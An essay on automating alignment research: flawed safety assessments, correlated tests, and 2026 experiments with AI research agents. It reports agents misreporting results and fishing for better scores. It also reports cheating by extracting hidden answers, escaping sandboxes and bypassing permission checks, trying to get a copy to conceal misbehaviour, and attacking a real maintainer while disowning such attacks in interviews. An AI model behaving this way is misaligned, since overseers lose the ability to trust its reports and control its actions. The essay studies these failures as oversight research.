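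A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that empirical research depends heavily on conceptual work too. The commenter expected that in some of Carlsmith's own examples of good empirical research, the researchers were not measuring what they thought they were. An AI trained mainly on experimental feedback could then become very good at running flawed experiments. This is a serious problem for a plan that starts with empirical research. A later experiment would sometimes reveal the flaw, but somebody would have to think of running it. For example, if a test of honesty really measured politeness, researchers could discover this by testing a blunt but honest model, which would score badly.

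### How an assessment can be wrong when no system is scheming

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this worry into a general argument. It supposes that the first generation of AI systems that do research is not scheming. These systems work with people to study how to align the next generation and to produce a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming either. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new systems, which then help to assess their own successors.

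If the research failed to find a way to align the next generation, the company would at least know. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that the research could appear to succeed when it hadn't. The company would then confidently deploy a misaligned system, even if everyone involved were honest.

A safety assessment depends on tasks that are hard to check. Nobody can safely put a very powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and count how often it does so. Researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test or the behaviour of a small model they have deliberately misaligned, and judge what the results imply about the real system. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they care about directly. Safety tasks that look mechanical also require judgement. An AI that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to interpret ambiguous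 cases and how to present its findings.

In other sciences, later work corrects mistakes of judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Alignment researchers may not have that much time, because an assessment that is too optimistic could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

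Human alignment researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems' errors will be harder for people to spot. One reason is that developers train AI systems to produce work that human reviewers approve of, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Further training removes 76 of those 80, but only 2 of the 20 that reviewers miss. The reports now contain only 22 errors, but reviewers catch just 4 of them, so the share they catch has fallen from 80% to about 18%. Someone who saw how rarely the reviewers found a problem could easily conclude that hardly any were left.

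AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who knew to look could easily correct that. Reviewers would find it much harder to notice if the model recognised from subtle features of the writing that another AI had written the test.

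The amount of work also makes review harder, since people with thousands of reports to read will check each one less carefully. Some arguments about how to align a superintelligence may use concepts that people can't understand. Once AI systems design the measures of alignment as well as improve models against them, a flaw in one measure could affect all later research that relies on it.

Bowkis and colleagues base these claims mostly on how AI systems are trained and how they differ from people. They do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written alignment research compared with human research, and they say only that the AI research could contain more errors after review. AI systems could also help reviewers find mistakes, which would offset some of the disadvantage. But the argument holds even if AI research is no worse than human research, as long as the remaining errors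 are serious enough, and hidden well enough, to make a dangerous system look safe.

### When the tests share a flaw

An assessment can reach the wrong conclusion even if every result in it is correct. Suppose ten papers each provide some evidence that a new system is not scheming. Together they look convincing, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could be invalid.

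Passing several tests is much stronger evidence if the tests fail independently. Suppose a developer has three tests, each of which misses a bad system 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, a bad system passes all three only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all share the same flaw, a bad system that passes one also passes the others, so it could pass all three as often as 10% of the time.

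Even a small overlap makes a large difference. In the middle row of this table, 2% of bad systems have a feature that defeats all three tests. The tests are otherwise independent, and each still misses 10% of bad systems. The last column assumes that the developer initially gives the system a 20% chance of being bad and that good systems always pass.

| How the tests are related | Bad systems that pass all three | Chance that a system that passes is bad |
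|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| 2% of bad systems defeat all three | about 2% | 0.5% |
| Completely shared flaw | 10% | 2.4% |

A developer who wrongly assumed that the tests were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 20 in the middle row and 100 in the last row. Adding more tests with the same weakness would hardly help. With ten tests instead of three, the risk would fall to one in ten billion if the tests were independent, but it would still be about 2% in the middle row.

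The developer could try to measure the overlap by running the tests on models it had deliberately misaligned. With a hundred such models, it would have about a one in eight chance of not seeing the 2% overlap at all. Comparing the tests in pairs might not reveal the problem either. Three tests could each miss 10% of bad systems, and each pair could miss 1% together, as independent tests would. All three together could still miss 1%, instead of the 0.1% expected from independent tests. Bowkis and colleagues warn about such dependencies, which appear only when people look at a whole group of results.

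Evidence from AI systems will probably be more correlated than evidence from human researchers, because copies of a model share their training. The people who review the evidence also share biases, and research projects often use the same methods. These correlations can change suddenly. If a new generation of AI learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

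Basing the assessment on only a few key studies would make the correlations easier to understand, but if an AI chose the studies, people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also mention drawing a network, as safety engineers do, to show which uncertainties depend on which others. This makes the known dependencies explicit, but somebody still has to think of any that aren't already known.

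### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Leike's original case for automated alignment research was partly that good ideas are easier to recognise than to come up with. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth completely rejects the stronger claim that checking solutions is generally easy, a view he attributes to Christiano.

Wentworth thinks that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find a fault that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects delegated alignment research to have similar unnoticed faults, because the people delegating it don't fully understand what they want or which features of the work matter. He still thinks delegation has a significant chance of succeeding, but doesn't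 expect it to work in most cases.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people benefit enormously from relying on work they couldn't do themselves, and that a product can be worth buying even if more research would reveal faults. This reader tended to find unexpected virtues in popular products. The reader also thought Wentworth had made the wrong comparison, and that the useful claim is that checking something is often easier than producing something equally complex. That can be true even when checking is hard.

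However, checking research can be easier than producing it and still take too long. If people can check research with a tenth of the effort it takes to do it, they will need ten years to check AI research that would have taken them a century. Checking is also sometimes harder than producing. For example, a programmer can write code using methods they know, but a reviewer has to understand whatever methods the programmer used. And when a product works only if a hundred workers all do their parts correctly, a worker may be unable to tell, even after it fails, whether their own part was to blame.

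Reviewers can reject anything they don't understand, so the danger may be limited to work that seems clear but is wrong. A good reviewer would probably rarely accept such work in a colleague's code, but Bowkis and colleagues give reason to think the reviewer would accept it more often from an AI trained to win their approval.

Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to Clymer's plan. Standard training methods can produce an AI that solves a problem when people can check whether it has been solved. But if people can't tell good alignment research from bad, the same methods will produce an AI that exploits the flaws in their judgement. He asks what simple principle would let Clymer avoid this.

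Clymer replied to this objection, which he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out", in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He argues that if AI systems learn to revise their views as reasonable people do, their graders don't need to start with accurate beliefs. He compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who keep a stone gliding in the right direction but don't place it on the target.

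In this approach, graders score how an AI responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Developers choose questions on which the graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policy will affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. They train several AI systems in slightly different ways, have them research and debate a decision at length, and combine their answers. To check whether the training worked, developers could withhold everything written after 2020 from the systems, then see whether they forecast later events better than people can and make the key discoveries of those years.

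Clymer thinks this will work only if the systems start out making a roughly honest effort and keep doing so as their research becomes too complex for people to grade. He thinks it plausible that an AI would instead learn to make its reasoning look good to people, since graders reward that. His answer to Yudkowsky therefore depends on progress in detecting and preventing serious misalignment.

One critic thought Clymer had left out most of the possibilities between an honest AI and a deliberately deceptive one. An AI might be unsure of its goals, or its goals might vary with the situation. The critic doubted that a group of such systems would keep one another aligned. Clymer replied that people are also unsure and inconsistent, and that human institutions still tend to correct their failures over time. The critic answered that we have much less experience with how AI systems change their minds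 than with how people do.

Another commenter argued that an AI could distinguish original research from work that people already know how to grade, unless its developers withheld so much knowledge that the AI might no longer be useful. This objection applies to any test that asks an AI to rediscover known results. If the AI can tell that the developer has the answers, good work on the test is weaker evidence that it will do good work on questions nobody has answered.

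Forecasts and withheld discoveries partly answer Yudkowsky, because the AI's answers can be checked against what happened without relying on graders' opinions. But they only test questions that eventually have a clear answer. To trust the AI on an overall safety strategy, the developer must still assume that good reasoning on those questions carries over to strategy.

### Training for work that people can't check

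Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining ways to train AI systems to do hard-to-check tasks well, and neither is ready. One is to train on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, where what a system learns on one task carries over to another. For example, developers might want an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade such designs, so they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn what makes models honest or dishonest.

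Developers couldn't tell whether an AI's skill at predicting the results of existing honesty tests had carried over to its designs, because checking would mean grading those designs, which they couldn't do in the first place. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, an AI that predicts their results perfectly may have learned nothing useful about it. Developers would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the skill carries over, or a better way to judge the designs.

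The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Most versions break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until their disagreement narrows to a single point that a person can decide.

Some of the smaller questions may still be too hard. Assessing a new system might require deciding how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model is, and experts could well disagree. Carlsmith doubts that a large group of people with no training in physics could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the work divided into small tasks and AI systems debating it for them. He thinks human experts should find it substantially easier to judge AI research that is only as advanced as their own. Breaking up a question helps as long as the parts are easier to judge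 than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far that is true of alignment research.

Combining the answers is also difficult. Existing methods mostly assume this is simple, as it is in a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step is correct. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. People could correctly judge that each of three tests misses 10% of bad systems and still not know whether the tests together miss 0.1%, 2% or 10%.

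Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies people could examine closely. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate AI could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. They would have fewer correlations to keep track of, but a high score would only show that the new studies matched the old ones, including any mistaken assumption the old ones shared.

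## What do the AI systems of 2026 show?

Several experiments in 2026 compared AI systems with human researchers on real research problems. The systems did very well when they could see from a score whether they were succeeding, and poorly when they had to judge that for themselves.

### A problem with a score

Wen and colleagues, including Leike, studied a small version of a central alignment problem, which is how to supervise a system smarter than its supervisor. A weak model labels examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. A good training method lets the stronger model do better than the weak one. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if every label had been correct.

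Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum, working about 800 hours in total.

The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' ability. They worked more hours than the two researchers and could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, so part of their score may come from methods tuned to that test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming data. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, it raised the score by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they drew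 out the model's preferences too crudely, so the method may still have promise. In Anthropic's later experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, the best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

People kept some important jobs. They gave each agent a different research direction, because agents without one soon converged on a few ideas and improved more slowly. They also had to design a score that the agents couldn't cheat, work that Clark (2026) undervalues in *Import AI 454* by treating the choice of directions as the only meaningful human role. The researchers only partly succeeded. On the mathematics data, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the programming data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also uncovered hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers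 hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. This supports Leike's old argument that good ideas are easier to recognise than to produce, at least for now. He and his colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce solutions that people can't easily check.

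### Research where the agent has to judge its own progress

Much of safety research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was designed for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to cover the cost of running the model itself, and further credit for experiments.

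The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey the researchers had run beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

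The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own early ones, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused.

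GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, repeated most of these failures on the second question, although it managed its money differently and spent it all in just over two days. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and the study's core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias might lead a grader to reject a borderline paper, but both of these fell far short of acceptance.

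These failures were at least obvious, which makes them less dangerous in safety research than failures that look like success. The AI reviewer rejected both papers, but since both were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognised bad research or would have rejected anything.

### Failure that looks like success

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents' reports were misleading. Each agent had to invent a training method that would improve a language model. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the published method and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips.

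On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may explain part of its poor result.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left these reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only briefly. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that these had little effect or that others had thought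 of them first. Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues saw much better conduct. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Smaller agents working under the main one misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. The same model therefore reported honestly in this study and misleadingly in Epoch's, plausibly because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a number, as were the agents that cheated in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. If so, the research tasks that suit AI systems best are also the ones on which they are most likely to cheat, and an honest record on one kind of task would be weak evidence about another.

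### Are the newest models better researchers?

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing its study. Both showed signs of remembering details of the human paper, so they had probably seen it in training, but neither fully matched its results. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, and did not say where the idea had come from. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out the right idea as well as coming up with it.

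Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is stronger still. Anthropic sells each of these models as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a review of an early version by the independent evaluator METR, which called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The model could do most of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

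The low scores from the summer may therefore understate what AI researchers can do now. Their judgement seems to be improving more slowly. In a biology exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2, like earlier models, made subtle but pervasive errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Epoch's agents may also have overrated the novelty of their training methods.

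### How often do models cheat?

METR (2026) also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to estimate how long a task, measured by the time it takes a human, the model could complete in half of its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results.

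Later models do much better in the companies' own tests. The first row of this table comes from OpenAI, and the other two are Anthropic's results, as reported in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) and by Help Net Security.

| Misbehaviour | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible | GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
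| Summarising its own coding work dishonestly | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Using passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test computer) | Claude Mythos 5: 39%; Mythos 5.1: 21% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The sandbox test was meant to tempt the model. It had more than 1,800 scenarios, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. The 3.1% rate in this test therefore does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work.

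A model that passes all 100 cases in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%. A measured rate of 0% is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the test, which companies don't always report. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical report on Astra did not give the number of questions in one of its tests of false statements.

In real use, models misbehave at lower rates but have far more opportunities to do so. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company's monitoring of internal use found that the model occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with those checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task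 and had no goal of its own. But a rate just under 0.01% would still be nearly a hundred such responses per million, and a team of AI researchers could produce millions of responses.

Honesty also improved only in some respects. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but under pressure it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. AI agents may also behave worse in groups than alone. Anthropic found that groups of agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, and most plans for automated research involve large groups.

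METR gives a reason for caution about extending the falling rates in the table towards zero. It found Sol's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably also catch something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to hide them. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

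Real progress would also produce fewer faults, and METR did not claim that newer models were hiding anything. But the better behaviour has come with signs that would make it harder to trust. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

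### An incident in July

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

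The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When the institute asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that it would be harmful. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its conduct, and a developer who relied on interviews would have judged it too favourably.

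Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret, as it was in the sandbox test.

In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". By September it had raised the rating to "low", and it attributed its greater uncertainty to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

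### Safe because they are weak

METR reviewed Anthropic's case for the "low" rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that the rating was correct as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and the alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

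METR had reasoned the same way about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It focused on measuring ability because it thought limited ability was the main thing keeping the risk down, and it expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

This kind of safety is real, but a handoff would remove it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 20% chance of being badly misaligned, and that a badly misaligned model of its ability would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.2%, which most people would call low. If its successor is just as likely to be misaligned but would then have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 10%. To keep the risk at 0.2%, the developer would have to cut the chance of misalignment from 20% to 0.4%.

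A system able to take over safety research would, by definition, be able to automate AI development. It would help design the tests, the monitoring and its own successor, so people could no longer rely on it being too weak to do serious damage. A clean record from weaker models is poor evidence that such a system would be safe, because misaligned weak models would probably have one too. In September, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 to be much less capable than its human researchers. That suggested the model posed less risk, but it also meant that nobody had yet tested alignment in a system strong enough for a handoff.

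### What companies require before models do research

Companies already use these models heavily in their own research. OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from debugging to reading results, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has said that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, although those few could be the most important. OpenAI also announced that Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card for these models doesn't mention this.

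The companies' main rules depend on what a model can do. OpenAI rates models' abilities under its Preparedness Framework and chooses safeguards to match. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol and Luna below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Google has similar thresholds for automating AI research and for accelerating it, and FutureSearch reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model reached neither.

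Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, which applies if the company observes or expects that acceleration. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. thezvi argued that the company should already have applied the threshold to Mythos 5.2, since METR's estimate of the current speed-up could not rule out that the pace of progress had doubled.

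A scheming model and an honest model with the same abilities would trigger these thresholds at the same time. Companies use the thresholds to decide when to be more careful, but a pass mark for alignment would have to show when they could safely be less careful.

Some newer requirements come closer to assessing the model itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes one review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. A safety case can rely on containment as well as alignment. For instance, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. These protections make it reasonable to let staff use a model whose motives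 are uncertain, but they would be much weaker once AI systems ran the containment themselves.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The wait gives staff time to find problems, but how much it helps depends on what they look for and what result would make them extend it.

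### How far do the results support a handoff?

Leike is hopeful in his January essay, *Alignment is not solved, but is increasingly looking solvable*, and the experiment he ran with colleagues suggests how the research could proceed. AI systems would take over the problems that people can score, which would free researchers to work on vaguer and riskier ideas. People would mainly design good measures. A general way to supervise stronger models with weaker ones could then help train AI on work that nobody can score.

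Wen and colleagues also question whether AI agents need good research taste, since agents that can easily try many ideas may not have to guess which one is best. This is reasonable when a score shows which idea worked best. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no such score, and they discarded their best ideas because they couldn't tell whether an idea was bad or had been tested badly.

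The sceptics' objection, as in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is about the measures themselves. Leike's plan leaves people to design the measures, so it is a good plan for delegation. It becomes a plan for handoff only if AI systems learn to design them too. The agents' skill at exploiting bad measures doesn't show that they would design good ones.

Clymer's standard is that AI agents should be more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. Current systems already meet the capability condition for some narrow tasks, most clearly weak-to-strong training. In the summer of 2026 they did not meet it for open-ended research, and they fell further short of Greenblatt's target of matching top experts, which includes strategic judgement that none of these experiments tested. The trust condition requires agents to be about as safe as they appear. The misleading write-ups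 in Epoch's experiment count directly against that, as does the mismatch between Mythos 5's statements about attacking and its actions.

An absolute limit on risk, such as Greenblatt's 0.5%, is harder to apply. METR's best guess is that the present risk is low, but a developer could not certify that the risk is below 0.5% using methods that might fail to detect a higher risk.

These results show that one alternative to a handoff is working fairly well. AI systems can already run large numbers of experiments while people choose the questions and check the answers, and in these studies the people caught the inflated results. As long as this arrangement keeps working, a developer gains little by removing the people from it. The results don't settle whether a handoff would be better than the alternatives, because that depends on how much time a developer has and what else it could do.

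## How uncertain is the threshold, and does it still matter if nobody knows where it is?

A developer considering handing safety research to an AI system may not know whether an alignment threshold exists, where it is, or how well aligned the system is. Evidence that reduces one of these uncertainties may not reduce the others.

### What kind of evidence would help

Whether a threshold exists depends on how alignment changes as AI systems build their successors, so the relevant evidence comes from mathematical models and from experiments over many generations. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their own descendants, some of which are better than others at producing successful ones. In the model, without further assumptions, this ability need not improve over time and can fall towards zero. If real usefulness and deception both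 help a system to reproduce, its descendants get better at both. The paper provisionally recommends selecting successors by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgement, but much of alignment research has no such criteria.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds thresholds in the circumstances AI systems face rather than in how aligned the first system is. In its model, each family of AI systems divides its effort between helping people and copying itself. Helping slows a family's growth, but a shared failure can disable many of its copies at once, and people may prefer to restore the ones that have helped them. Natural selection then favours some helpfulness as insurance, unless people are too bad at telling which systems have helped or the systems can restore themselves well enough without people.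 A handoff would probably make both of these conditions more likely. However, the model leaves out AI systems that deliberately try to align their successors, which is what advocates of handoff are counting on.

Someone who is sure that a threshold exists may still have little idea where it lies. Estimates of how fast new misalignment appears would help, but they would need to be precise, since a small change in one rate removed the threshold from EleutherAI's model. Expert opinion is not much help either. In October 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which people should let AI systems build ever better successors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes suggestions ranging from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. One person left the group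 because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list.

Conitzer thinks the members disagreed mainly because they expected different results. The process might produce a stronger version of today's AI, an AI that runs factories and robots, or an AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp. A system might be aligned enough to manage the first but fall far short of what the last requires. Experts also disagree about how hard alignment is, which depends on the available methods as well as on how high the threshold is. According to *How hard a problem is alignment*, clear evidence that the problem was about as big as the Apollo moon programme would justify far more funding, and clear evidence that it was impossible would justify a pause.

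Tests, audits and studies of a model's internals provide evidence about how aligned a particular system is, but much less about where the threshold lies. Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. A good result therefore shows that a system behaves well on today's tasks, but not how well it would have to behave after a handoff. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that an assessment of systems that will do alignment research should also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next generation of systems.

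### How an unknown step becomes a slope

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how uncertainty changes the effect of a threshold. Players in groups of six received $40 each and could pay into a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, every player in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

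Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. For them, paying in $119 was no better protection than paying in nothing, and the last dollar made all the difference. Other groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $240. Their chance of avoiding the loss was

*p* = *Q* / 240

where *Q* is the total they paid in. Every dollar now raised the chance by about 0.4 percentage points. The threshold was still a single number, but because the players didn't know it, the best they could do was treat safety as a matter of degree.

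An alignment threshold is probably more likely to be in some places than in others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer's best guess is 70 on a 100-point scale. Its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, which means that the threshold has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 60 and 80. If the developer knew its system's alignment exactly, the chance that the system passed would be:

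| Alignment of the system | Chance that it is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2% |
| 60 | 16% |
| 70 | 50% |
| 80 | 84% |
| 90 | 98% |

If a developer's estimate of the threshold is normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, raising a system's alignment from 70 to 80 adds 34 percentage points to the chance that it meets the threshold. Going from 80 to 90 adds only 14. Improvements are therefore worth most near where the developer expects the threshold to be. As the developer learns more and the uncertainty shrinks, the same improvement near that point raises the chance by more. With a standard deviation of 2, going from 68 to 72 would raise it from 16% to 84%.

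Doubt about whether a threshold exists also changes the slope. If there is a 20% chance that no level of alignment is good enough, every figure in the table falls by a fifth, and the chance of having enough alignment can never exceed 80%. If safety instead increases gradually with alignment, each improvement reduces the risk. The developer has a reason to improve alignment in all of these cases, though the size of the benefit varies.

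### What stays all-or-nothing

A system with an estimated 84% chance of passing is either above the threshold or below it, not 84% safe. Conitzer makes a similar point about starting a process of self-improvement with an AI that does alignment research in charge and no further human involvement. He says the system people start with is "either successfully aligned with humanity, or it is not". As a possible exception, he notes that people would in a sense still be contributing if the AI could simulate them faithfully.

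The point of no return is also binary. A developer who discovers a mistake before that point can still stop and retrain the system, but nobody can afterward. People may not notice when they pass it, especially if they lose control gradually. A company that makes a thousand small bets, each with an 84% chance of success, can expect to win about 840 of them. Humanity may get only one handoff, so there may be no later successes to make up for a failure.

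### How large should the safety margin be?

The developer doesn't know its system's alignment exactly either. Suppose the invented estimate of the threshold is still 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the system's measured alignment is 80, with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 10.

The system appears to be 10 points above the threshold. The uncertainty about that gap combines both errors:

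√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1

The gap is therefore about 0.71 standard deviations, which on a bell curve gives a 76% chance that the system passes. To be 95% confident, the developer needs a gap of 1.64 standard deviations, or about 23 points, so the system would have to score about 93. Better information lowers that score:

| Uncertainty about the threshold | Measurement error | Score needed for 95% confidence |
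|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 93 |
| 10 | 5 | 88 |
| 10 | 0 | 86 |
| 5 | 5 | 82 |

Halving the measurement error lowers the required score by about five points, but removing the rest lowers it by only two more. Beyond some point, a developer gains more from research on the threshold than from better tests.

Engineers use the same kind of calculation to check products. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal measurement (OIML), gives the example of a drinks container that must withstand a pressure of 490 kilopascals. One container bursts at a measured pressure of 509.7 kilopascals, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6, so there is a 99% chance that it met the requirement. The guide treats the limit as fixed and known. Engineers can also burst one container to learn about others like it, whereas nobody can safely let a handoff fail in order to learn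 from it.

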